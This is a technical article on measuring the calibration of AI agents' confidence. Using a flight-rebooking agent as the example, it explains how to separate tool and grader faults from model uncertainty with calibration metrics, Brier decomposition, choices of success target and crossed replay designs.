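# Separating environment noise from model uncertainty when measuring the calibration of AI agents

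## Agents, calibration and the sources of uncertainty

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling tools and reading what they return. Agents book travel, edit databases and run commands, and some of these actions are hard to reverse, so the people in charge of an agent want to know how likely a given run is to succeed. The agent's confidence, a number between 0 and 1, is meant to estimate that probability. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual success rate. For example, an agent is calibrated at 80% confidence if about 80% of its runs at that level succeed. Counting successes and failures at each confidence level doesn't distinguish runs that failed because the model was wrong from runs that failed because a tool, a server or the grading program malfunctioned.

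### A flight-rebooking agent

One example is an agent that rebooks airline passengers after a cancellation. It has three tools: one looks up a booking, one asks an availability service for free seats on other flights, and one changes the booking. The availability service sometimes times out or returns an empty list for a route that has free seats. Another language model plays the passenger and answers the agent's questions, such as whether a stopover is acceptable or whether she needs to arrive tonight. When the agent has finished, a grader, in this case a short program, compares the airline's database with the correct final state and records success or failure.

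The environment is everything outside the model that affects the run, which here means the tools and the servers behind them, the simulated passenger, any limit on time or memory, and the grader. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including every action the agent took and every observation it received. In a short trajectory, the agent might look up the booking and receive the record, search for seats and receive a time-out, then search again and receive two flights. It might then ask the passenger which flight she wants, receive her choice, change the booking and receive a confirmation.

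Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, who also use a flight-booking agent as their example, put this into a formula. Write $A_i$ for the agent's action at turn $i$, $O_i$ for the observation that follows, and $E_i$ for the state, by which they mean the log of the conversation so far together with the contents of the database, which the agent can see only through its tools. The probability of a whole trajectory of $T$ turns is then, in slightly simplified notation,

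$$P(\text{trajectory}) = P(E_0,O_0)\prod_{i=1}^{T} P_{\text{model}}(A_i \mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})\; P_{\text{env}}(O_i \mid A_i,E_i).$$

$E_0$ is the task and $O_0$ is the user's opening request. Each turn contributes one factor for the model's choice of action and one for the environment's response. Environment noise is part of $P_{\text{env}}$ and is the variation in what the environment returns or records when the agent takes the same action in the same state. For example, a flight search might return two flights and then none when sent twice in the same minute, with no seat sold in between.

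### Chance, ignorance and sampling variation

Researchers usually sort uncertainty by whether more knowledge could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself and remains however much one learns. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the example of a fair coin, where no extra training data or context would improve on a forecast of 50% heads. The rebooking task has aleatoric uncertainty because another traveller may buy the last seat on the afternoon flight between the agent's search and its booking call. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know. For example, the model may be unsure whether a passenger's discount ticket can be moved to a partner airline, which it could find out by checking the fare conditions.

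The distinction is useful because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different actions. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent lacking a fact should look it up or hand the case over, while one facing an ambiguous request should ask what the other person meant. They also note that the distinction is not always clear. Noise from an unreliable tool is aleatoric to the agent at the moment of the call, yet the agent can often reduce it by calling again or checking a second source. *Position* (2025) goes further, arguing that the traditional two-way division is unsuitable for language-model agents altogether.

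People easily mistake a third source of variation, sampling variation, for environment noise or model uncertainty. Sampling variation is the difference between runs that comes from the model's own random choice of words. A language model writes its output token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each point it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. In most settings the software then draws one of them at random, so two runs with the same model, prompt and tool responses can differ. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this decoding uncertainty in *The Origins of Stochasticity* and treat it as separate from ambiguity in the input and doubt about the model's parameters.

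Variation across repeated runs does not reliably show whether an agent lacks knowledge. Suppose the rebooking model has wrongly learned that every discount ticket can move to a partner airline. In twenty runs it makes the same forbidden change twenty times, so its runs show no variation even though it doesn't know the rule. An agent's choices can also vary when it lacks no relevant knowledge. If two flights suit the passenger equally well, it may pick one in half the runs and the other in the rest. Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem, since a high uncertainty score at one step does not reveal whether the agent lacked knowledge or had several valid moves.

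Formal methods have the same problem. The standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, which can be written exactly in terms of entropy, compares many plausible versions of a model and counts their disagreement as epistemic. A deployed language model is a single version. Lin and colleagues observe that if one treats it as the only candidate, the disagreement is zero by construction, so the method counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even the part that comes from missing knowledge.

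### Where a confidence score comes from

One way to measure an agent's confidence is to ask it for its probability of success, either at the end of the run or at each step. This works with any model and takes little extra compute, but Oh and colleagues note that it has no theoretical basis and that a long conversation full of noisy observations tends to inflate the stated probability. A second option is to use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. This takes no extra compute, but providers of leading models often do not expose these probabilities, and an average over thousands of tokens of free text carries less information than the probability of a one-word answer.

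One can also run the agent several times and use the agreement among the runs as the score. This takes a lot of compute for long tasks, and it gives the highest score to an agent that breaks the same fare rule in all twenty runs. Finally, a separate predictor can learn to estimate success from past runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes one that uses features of the whole trajectory, such as how spread out the model's word probabilities were in the early steps and how its confidence changed from step to step. Because such a predictor learns from recorded outcomes, any fault that corrupts them will also affect the predictor.

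### Measuring calibration

Let $c$ be the confidence in a run and $Y$ its outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The confidence is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it takes,

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p.$$

The calibration gap at a given confidence is the observed success rate minus that confidence. Suppose the rebooking agent states a confidence of 0.8 on ten runs and six succeed. The gap is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and a negative gap means overconfidence. With only ten runs, however, this gap could be due to chance, since an agent with a true success rate of exactly 0.8 would have about a 12% chance of six or fewer successes.

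To get one figure for all runs, the usual practice is to sort them into $M$ bins by confidence and average the sizes of the gaps. With $n_m$ of the $N$ runs in bin $m$, a success rate of $s_m$ there and an average confidence of $c_m$, the expected calibration error is

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert s_m-c_m\rvert .$$

ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so an overconfident agent and an underconfident one can both have an ECE of 0.2, and the signed gaps are worth keeping alongside it. ECE also depends on the binning. Lin and colleagues warn that the number of bins, and the choice between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of runs, can change which of two methods scores better.

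The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-Y_i)^2 .$$

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed that it splits into three parts. Let the confidence take $K$ distinct values $c_k$, each on $n_k$ runs with success rate $s_k$, and let $\bar{s}$ be the success rate over all runs. Then $\mathrm{BS}=\mathrm{REL}-\mathrm{RES}+\mathrm{UNC}$, where

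$$\mathrm{REL}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(s_k-c_k)^2,\qquad \mathrm{RES}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(s_k-\bar{s})^2,\qquad \mathrm{UNC}=\bar{s}(1-\bar{s}).$$

Reliability (REL) is the penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution (RES) is the credit for sorting runs into groups that actually succeed at different rates. Base-rate uncertainty (UNC) depends only on the overall success rate, so it does not measure aleatoric uncertainty. An agent that succeeds on 40% of its runs has the same UNC whether its failures came from a broken server or its own mistakes.

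Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a derivation that makes the terms easy to compute from three Brier scores. The first is the score of the original confidences. The second is the score after each confidence is replaced by the success rate observed at that confidence, and its improvement over the first is the reliability term. The third is the score after every confidence is replaced by the overall success rate. This third score is the base-rate uncertainty, and the amount by which it is worse than the second is the resolution.

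Suppose the rebooking agent has ten runs at a confidence of 0.8, of which six succeed, and another ten at 0.4, of which two succeed. Then 8 of the 20 runs succeed, a rate of 0.4. The last column of the table gives AUROC, a ranking measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Forecast for the twenty runs | ECE | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score | AUROC |
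|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: 0.8 on ten runs, 0.4 on ten | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Corrected: 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Constant: 0.4 on every run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 40% of the runs it scores at 0.4 succeed. But it gives the same number to a run that is going well and one that is about to go wrong, so it can't help anyone decide which runs to stop. A low ECE alone therefore doesn't show that a forecast is useful. The stated confidences have an ECE of 0.20, but they do carry information, which a simple correction brings out. Their Brier score only equals the constant's because their resolution and reliability terms cancel. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states that a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability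 term.

Resolution does not measure whether higher confidence goes with higher success rates. Had the agent stated 0.4 on the ten runs that mostly succeeded and 0.8 on the ten that mostly failed, RES would still be 0.04, while the Brier score would rise to 0.40. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a classifier that is always wrong with full certainty has the highest possible resolution. The reliability term and AUROC both detect this reversal.

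Murphy's identity is exact only when each group of runs shares a single confidence value. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe showed that bins with mixed values require two more terms, one for the variance of the forecasts within the bins and one for their covariance with the outcomes. When they used few bins for forecasts of sea surface temperature, the three-term sum exceeded the true score by up to 25%. Grouping runs by stated value avoids the problem if an agent only states round figures such as 0.7 or 0.8, but not if its confidence scores are computed from word probabilities.

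On these measures agents have mostly done badly. Oh and colleagues tested word probabilities and stated confidence with two models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, on the retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The AUROC for predicting a run's success or failure ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. Lin and colleagues, using traces from four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Training can improve calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for step confidences that matched the eventual outcome of the run, and its ECE in a simulated household environment fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), tools that fetch evidence from noisy sources, such as web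 search, systematically make agents overconfident. Such a negative gap may mean that the agent trusts bad search results too readily, or that bad results lower the success rate of an agent whose judgement is otherwise sound.

All of these measures start from a record of successes and failures that the model and its environment produce together. Suppose that in two of the four failures among the ten runs at 0.8, the agent called the availability service correctly, received an empty list for a route with free seats, and told the passenger that nothing was available. If both runs would have succeeded with a working service, the success rate would then have been eight in ten and the gap zero, for the same model stating the same confidence. A grader that passes a booking in breach of the fare rules raises the success rate and can hide real overconfidence. The ECE and the Brier score cannot separate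 these effects of the environment from the model's own calibration. Lin and colleagues stress that no amount of introspection on the model can estimate the noise of tools, because that noise lies outside the model. The formula of Oh and colleagues includes a factor for the environment, but they concede that it may not suit unreliable observations or a randomly changing environment, and they leave both largely aside.

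## Choosing which success the confidence should predict

Anyone measuring an agent's calibration first has to decide which event the confidence should predict. One option is as-deployed success, which means the agent succeeds in the environment as it is, faults included. Another is working-environment success, which means the agent would have succeeded if every tool and the grader had worked as specified.

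Suppose the availability service fails on 20% of runs. The rebooking agent searches only once per run and can't rebook anyone without a list of seats. When the service returns a correct list, the agent makes the right booking 90% of the time. As-deployed success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Working-environment success is 0.90 if the service fails equally often on easy and hard cases.

An agent that states 0.90 on every run has a calibration gap of −0.18 for as-deployed success and 0 for working-environment success. If it states 0.72 instead, the gaps are 0 and +0.18. If it states 0.81, they are −0.09 and +0.09.

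The same conflict arises whenever faults occur, apart from one coincidence. Write $Y$ for the recorded outcome, as before, and $W$ for the outcome in a working environment. Runs that succeed either way add equally to both success rates, so they cancel in the difference:

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid c=p)-\Pr(W=1\mid c=p)=\Pr(Y=1,W=0\mid c=p)-\Pr(Y=0,W=1\mid c=p).$$

The first term on the right is the rate of false successes at that confidence, and the second is the rate of false failures. If a score were calibrated for both targets, the left side would be $p-p=0$, so false successes and false failures would have to be equally common at every confidence value. This could happen by accident if, at each confidence, a faulty grader wrongly passed 5% of the runs and the service spoiled another 5% that should have succeeded. The calibration figures would then be the same for both targets, even though a tenth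 of the records were wrong.

Working-environment success depends on the behaviour the specification guarantees. If the airline's contract with the availability service allows time-outs on 1% of calls, the evaluator has to decide whether those time-outs count as faults. Some bad luck is not a fault under any specification. If another traveller buys the last seat mid-run, every tool has worked correctly, and the run fails under both definitions. Working-environment success also describes a rate over many runs better than a single failed run. Even if the service had returned its list, the model might have made a mistake in some runs but not others, because it samples its words.

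### Who needs which

An operator who must decide whether to let a run proceed needs as-deployed success, because a passenger stuck at the airport is no better off if the model reasoned well. Hathidara defines the confidence at each step as the probability that the run finally succeeds, given everything that has happened so far. The operator can use it to decide whether to let the run continue, check it or hand it to a person. He rejects the correctness of the current step as a target because long tasks usually have many valid paths, so "the correct step" has no clear meaning.

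Research on image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image, offers a more general argument for as-deployed success. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), calibration should reflect all sources of predictive uncertainty. This supports as-deployed success only if one has already decided to predict the recorded outcome, because a forecast of working-environment success can also reflect all the uncertainty about its own event, and faults in the service are not part of that event. Studies can also adopt the as-deployed target through the label they use. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the environment determines whether a run counts as a success, so any fault in it counts against the agent's confidence.

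Operators who want to intervene mid-run have reason to distrust the agent's stated confidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, reports that stated confidence averaged 77% halfway through the runs, though only 31% of the runs succeeded. The expected calibration error at that point was 0.46, the same as the difference between the two averages, so the agents must have been overconfident in practically every confidence bin. Gaps of opposite sign would have made the error larger. At the end of the runs, average confidence was still 65%. These figures compare confidence with the recorded outcome, so operators can use them to judge how far to discount the agent's stated confidence.

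An evaluator who compares models usually needs working-environment success. Suppose two models behave identically, state 0.90 confidence, and succeed on 90% of runs when the service works. One is tested in a week when the service fails on 20% of runs, the other in a week when it fails on 5%. Their as-deployed success rates are 0.72 and 0.855, so their gaps are −0.18 and −0.045. The first model looks four times as overconfident as the second only because the service failed more often during its test.

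Working-environment success doesn't measure how well a model copes with faults, which an evaluator may care about. A model that searches again after a time-out and a model that gives up get the same credit, because in the hypothetical case the service works for both. To compare their recovery, the evaluator should run both models with the same faults and measure as-deployed success.

The question the agent is asked has to match the kind of success its confidence is scored against. Hathidara's prompt asks for the confidence that the episode will ultimately succeed, which means as-deployed success. If the rebooking agent knows that the service is unreliable and correctly answers 0.72, it would look underconfident by 0.18 when scored against working-environment success. An evaluator who wants both figures can ask for two confidences, one for the run as it will happen and one for the run with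 every tool working.

### What counts as irreducible depends on the allowed actions

The as-deployed success rate of 0.72 applies when the agent searches only once. If it may search up to three times and the faults are independent, all three searches fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and as-deployed success rises to 0.992 × 0.9, or about 0.89. If the fault is an outage that lasts the whole run, extra searches don't help and success stays at 0.72. The table also includes a mixed case, in which the service is down for the whole run in 10% of runs, and in the other runs each search fails independently with probability 1/9. In all three cases, a single search fails 20% of the time and working-environment success is 0.90.

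| How the faults behave | One search | Up to three searches | After one time-out, two searches left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent on every search | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Outage for the whole run | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Half of the faults from outages | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

The fault rate alone therefore doesn't determine what an operator's confidence should be. The last column gives Hathidara's target just after the first search times out. An agent that knows faults are independent should barely lower its confidence, but one that knows they are outages should drop it to zero. A time-out shouldn't change confidence in working-environment success, because it gives no information about whether the model would have handled a seat list correctly.

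Other fields also classify uncertainty by what someone can do about it. In engineering risk analysis, *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example in which two classes of data overlap when the learner knows only one feature of each item. More data of that type cannot separate them, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the learner can also measure a second feature, the classes separate. The remaining uncertainty is about where the boundary lies, which is epistemic, and learning the boundary now takes more data.

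*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) turns this into a calculation that starts from a decision and the loss it can incur. As *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarises the proposal, predictive uncertainty is the expected loss of the best decision given the model's beliefs. Epistemic uncertainty is how much one expects this loss to fall after collecting more data under a stated policy.

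The proposal concerns data for training a model, but a repeated tool call can play the same role. Suppose a failed run has a loss of 1 and a successful run has a loss of 0. The rebooking agent's expected loss is 0.28 with one search and about 0.11 with three independent searches. The 0.17 difference is epistemic if the policy allows retries. If the airline allows only one search per run, none of the loss can be reduced this way, even though the service and the model are the same.

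### Where tool noise belongs

Researchers who study agents disagree about how to classify tool noise. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the randomness of the environment, which the agent can't eliminate and must cope with. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the limits of the agent's own reasoning, such as hallucinations, gaps in logic and memory failures, which better reasoning or outside knowledge can reduce. This scheme is appealing because it separates the environment from the model, which is roughly the division that someone measuring calibration wants.

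But they assume the mapping without testing it. Their system asks the agent for a single confidence and an explanation at each step, and makes it reconsider when the confidence falls below a threshold. On tasks in a simulated household, the final confidence had a calibration error of 0.17, compared with 0.31 for an agent without these checks. This supports using stated confidence to control an agent, but it doesn't support the mapping, since the method never measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

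The retry example also counts against the mapping. If faults are independent, two more searches remove most of the loss the service causes, so the agent can eliminate much of the environment's noise. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe a second complication. When an agent records a mistake in its history, later steps treat it as fact. If the rebooking agent wrongly notes that a passenger's ticket can't be changed, the note later works like an outside constraint, although the model produced it.

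Lin and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty: aleatoric, epistemic, tool or environment, uncertainty that accumulates over steps, and uncertainty that passes between agents. They treat tools and environments as a separate source because the agent can sometimes reduce their noise. They also give a response for each source, which for an unreliable tool is to verify the result or query again.

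This is the more useful scheme for sorting the causes of failure, since a time-out goes into the tool category whether or not a retry would have helped. Its weakness is that the categories can overlap, because "tool" describes where uncertainty arises and "aleatoric" describes whether anyone can remove it. An outage could belong to both, so the five categories can't be expected to add up to a total.

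Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents*, another version of their paper on flight-booking agents, put the emphasis on uncertainty that falls as the agent interacts. They measure uncertainty $U$ with entropy or a similar quantity, which turns the product of probabilities along a trajectory into a sum:

$$U(\text{trajectory})=U(E_0,O_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\,U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})+U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\,\big].$$

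No term is negative, so the total can never fall as the run gets longer. They consider this wrong for an agent that asks good questions. In their alternative, when an action gathers information, the total falls by the amount of information the reply gives about the user's original request. Asking the passenger whether she accepts a stopover would lower the total, while a step in which the agent only reasons would raise it.

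The evidence from Oh and colleagues supports the criticism more than the remedy. On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the average uncertainty per turn barely distinguished failed runs from successful ones. In the telecom tasks it even fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. But the subtraction rule is a prototype and handles faulty tools poorly. If the availability service wrongly returns an empty list, the rule lowers the total unless the information term accounts for the service's error rate. One cannot simply get that error rate from the agent's model. When Oh and colleagues had that model assign probabilities to the simulated user's messages, the resulting uncertainties differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages.

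### Is the two-way split itself at fault?

*Position*, by Kirchhof and two colleagues, argues that the aleatoric–epistemic split is inconsistent even when no agents are involved. Its example is a learner who has narrowed the probability of an event to either 0 or 1 and finds both equally plausible. The rebooking agent would be in this position if it found it equally plausible that a fare rule always allows a change or never does.

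The standard entropy formula, where $\theta$ stands for the candidate models, splits the total uncertainty into two parts:

$$H\big(p(y\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]+I(y;\theta\mid x).$$

The left side is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. Each candidate is certain of its own answer, so the first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is 0. The epistemic part, the candidates' disagreement, is therefore 1 bit, the highest possible value. Another school measures epistemic uncertainty by how many candidates remain, and puts it close to zero here because only two are left out of all the values between 0 and 1.

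A separate argument about agents concerns time. At any fixed point in a conversation, the agent has only the information collected so far, so one can call the remaining uncertainty irreducible. But the agent could also ask another question, which makes the same uncertainty reducible. The uncertainty then counts as epistemic until the agent stops asking, and becomes epistemic again if it thinks of a new question. Ou and colleagues also find the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty too crude for language models, though they still accept it as a conceptual foundation.

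The numerical evidence in *Position* comes largely from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which tested 19 uncertainty methods on image classifiers. Twelve of these methods produce a spread of predictions, which the entropy formula requires. For all twelve, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was between 0.78 and 0.99. A rank correlation of 1 means that both estimates put the images in the same order, so they gave nearly the same information.

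Mucsányi and colleagues attribute the high correlation to the formulas. They estimate that a correlation of at most 0.45 is unavoidable on ImageNet, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, so the models know less about them. When they paired two unrelated estimators, one based on an image's distance from the training data and the other on an ordinary classifier's probabilities, the correlation was only 0.15. A high correlation between two estimates from the same formula therefore doesn't show that the two kinds of uncertainty are inseparable.

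*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) explains how aleatoric and epistemic estimates can be correlated. It examines two methods that compute the epistemic estimate by dividing the aleatoric estimate by a second learned number, so the two estimates share a factor. The training objective strengthens the link by pushing the divisor down where the data are noisier. The rank correlation between the estimates was 1.00 for one of these methods.

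Low correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates doesn't prove that they have been usefully separated either. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains the two estimates separately and reports correlations between them of about 0.17 to 0.21. In the same experiments, however, the epistemic estimate had a correlation of less than 0.03 with the model's errors, so it was almost no help in predicting when the model would be wrong. The paper also cites a proof that no function of a model's predictive distribution alone can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. An agent's stated confidence carries no more information about its chance of success than that distribution does, so one shouldn't expect to recover the split from it.

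The correlation results are thus evidence against particular estimators, most of them built for image classifiers, but not against the argument about time. *Position* itself says that even perfectly separated estimates wouldn't settle which uncertainties an agent can reduce in a conversation. It also accepts that the two terms remain useful if their users define them and state their purpose.

A calibration study can avoid most of this dispute by choosing between as-deployed and working-environment success, because that choice fixes the event the confidence predicts without settling whether the uncertainty about it is aleatoric or epistemic. The study still needs to state which actions the agent may take, since changing the retry limit can move as-deployed success from 0.72 to 0.89.

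### Making and stating the choice

The target should depend on the decision the confidence will inform. If the decision concerns a particular run, such as whether to let it proceed, the target is as-deployed success, measured with the same tools and retry limit as in deployment. If the decision concerns the model, such as which one to buy or whether to retrain it, the target is working-environment success. For comparing how well agents recover from faults, the target is as-deployed success with the same faults for every agent.

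A report should state the choice in one sentence that names the event, the moment at which the agent gives its confidence, and the actions it may take. For an operator of the rebooking agent, the sentence could be:

Confidence is the probability that the live system will record the run as a success, taking faults into account. The agent states it just before changing the booking, and each run allows at most three seat searches.

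For an evaluator comparing models, it could be:

> Confidence is the probability that the run would succeed if all tools and the grader worked as specified. The agent states it just before changing the booking. Each run allows at most three seat searches, and every time-out counts as a fault.

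## Running the agent repeatedly to measure the environment's share

The records of a live system don't directly show how often an agent succeeds when its environment works, because they mix runs in which the service worked with runs in which it failed. Dropping the runs with a failed service can bias the estimate, since outages may fall on busy days, when the cases are harder. A safer method is to run the agent many times on the same task, varying the environment and the model's random choices separately. Statisticians call this a crossed design, because it combines every setting of the environment with every setting of the model's random choices.

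### Crossing environment conditions with model samples

Suppose the rebooking agent now has two ways of working. It can search the availability service for seats, as before, or it can skip the search and try to book flights straight from the published timetable, some of which will be full. A crossed design for one task then has four steps:

1. Choose the environment conditions. Here the service either works for the whole run or is down for the whole run. The passenger, the database and the grader stay the same.
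2. Let the model start the task several times. Stop each run once the agent has chosen a plan but hasn't acted on it, and save the conversation. The conditions can't have influenced the plan, because they differ only in a service that the agent hasn't called yet.
3. Continue every saved conversation under every condition, several times each. One plan under one condition is a cell.
4. Compute the success rate in each cell, then average over plans and conditions, weighting each condition by how often it occurs in deployment.

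Saving the conversation is more reliable than fixing the model's random seed, because a seed does not guarantee that a remote model will repeat itself exactly (Khatchadourian, 2026, *Replayable Financial Agents*). An evaluator who can't save and resume conversations can still measure how much a condition changes the success rate by running the agent independently under each one. To compare how the same plan fares under each condition, the evaluator would also need to sort the runs by plan afterwards.

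### Holding the environment fixed

Step 3 assumes that the evaluator can set up the same condition repeatedly. One way is to restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the database or machine, before each run. A snapshot fixes the stored data, but not necessarily everything the agent sees. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, restored an identical state before each run, but one model's scores on the same task still ranged from 0 to 0.679 across three runs. The paper concludes that the environment can't explain the difference.

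*GUI-HARVEST* (2026) suggests that this conclusion is too quick. It found that desktop environments differ even after clean resets because of clocks, notifications and the timing of screen updates. In one example, two runs matched for four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite scores. The wide range in SaaS-Bench may still come mostly from the model, but the reset alone doesn't prove it.

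A simulator, a program that imitates the service, lets the evaluator control faults directly, but those faults may not resemble real ones. If real outages last an hour and simulated time-outs affect each call independently, the simulator will make retrying look more useful than it is.

The remaining option is replay, in which the evaluator feeds the agent recorded tool responses. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists four conditions for a valid replay:

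- The task, starting state, code and settings are fixed.
- The agent's own software behaves deterministically when it receives the same inputs.
- The recording captures every model response, tool response, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.
- The replay checks that a request matches the recorded one, in position and content, before returning the recorded result.

The requirement to capture everything is hard to meet. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, without calling a model. Under the declared settings, only 42 runs reproduced the same printed output, database changes and verdict. Also resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised this to 68.

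Most of the 26 extra matches involved differences only in printed text, such as the expiry details of login tokens. When Liu and Lu compared only the database changes and the verdict, the gap between the two settings shrank from 26 runs to 4. Fixed code ignores a changed expiry time, but a live agent reads the text and may act on it, so the smaller gap isn't necessarily the relevant one for a crossed design. They also found that in one run that passed every check under both settings, the same password-reset call returned the same response but wrote different data to the database, because the two random-number generators had reached different points.

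Replay fails once the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording. If the recorded agent searched for afternoon flights and the new run searches for morning flights, there is no recorded response to return. This happens often in a crossed design, because the design includes new model samples. Khatchadourian's results give an idea of how often. When he ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 synthetic data-repair cases, it reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. This comparison ignores the calls' arguments, so all three runs made identical calls in at most 26% of cases.

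The evaluator therefore needs a rule for calls that don't match the recording. Returning an empty result introduces a fault that the real service never had. Discarding the run biases the sample towards runs that resemble the recording. It is better to pass the call to a simulator or a restored snapshot, and to use the recording only up to the point where the saved conversations branch.

*Chronicle* (2026) describes a system that runs chosen parts of an agent live, replays the others from a recording, and checks how many calls go to each replayed part. On six recorded failures, full replay reproduced every run identically in 20 repetitions. Those runs repeated the recorded behaviour, but a crossed design also requires the environment to respond sensibly to new behaviour.

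### Splitting the variance of one task

Once the cells are full, the law of total variance separates the sources of variation. Write $Y$ for the outcome, 1 or 0, and $V$ for the environment condition. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid V]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid V)\big].$$

The first term on the right measures how much the success rate differs between conditions. The second is the average variance within a condition. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same law to separate variance between test questions from variance between a model's repeated answers.

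Let $G$ be the model's plan. Since the model chooses it before the condition can have any effect, $G$ and $V$ are independent, and the variance splits into four parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid V])}_{\text{environment}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid G])}_{\text{plan}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{interaction}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid V,G)]}_{\text{remaining chance}}.$$

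The interaction $I$ is the variance of the cell success rates minus the environment and plan terms. It is positive when the effect of the environment depends on which plan the model picked.

In the rebooking task, suppose the service is up 80% of the time. In half its runs, the model picks the plan that needs the service, which always succeeds if the service is up and never if it is down. In the other half, it books from the timetable, which succeeds half the time whether or not the service is up.

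| Success rate | Service up (80%) | Service down (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan that needs the service (half of runs) | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Plan without the service (half of runs) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Overall success is 0.65, so the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The calculation of the four parts is:

- **Environment:** The success rates are 0.75 with the service up and 0.25 with it down. Their variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.04.
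- **Plan:** The rates are 0.80 and 0.50, each half the time. Their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.0225.
- **Interaction:** The four cells have a variance of 0.4 × 1² + 0.5 × 0.5² − 0.65² = 0.1025. Subtracting 0.04 and 0.0225 leaves 0.04.
- **Remaining chance:** Only the timetable plan has an uncertain outcome within a cell. Its variance is 0.25 and it accounts for half the runs, which gives 0.125.

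The environment's share of the variance is thus 0.04 out of 0.2275, or 18%, if it includes only the environment's own term. The share is larger if one fixes the plan first and then measures the variance between conditions. That variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1² = 0.16 for the plan that needs the service and 0 for the other plan. The average is 0.08, or 35% of the total, because this calculation assigns the whole interaction to the environment. Fixing the environment first assigns the interaction to the plan instead, which raises the plan's part from 0.0225 to 0.0625.

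Neither order is more correct. The interaction exists because an outage hurts only a run whose plan needs the service, so either repairing the service or choosing the other plan would prevent the failure. Splitting the interaction equally would put the environment's share at 0.06, but an equal split is only a convention. A study should therefore report the interaction separately.

The split also depends on how often each condition occurs. If the evaluator ran half the tests with the service down and didn't reweight them, the environment and interaction terms would each rise to 0.0625. The plan term would fall to zero, since both plans would then succeed half the time.

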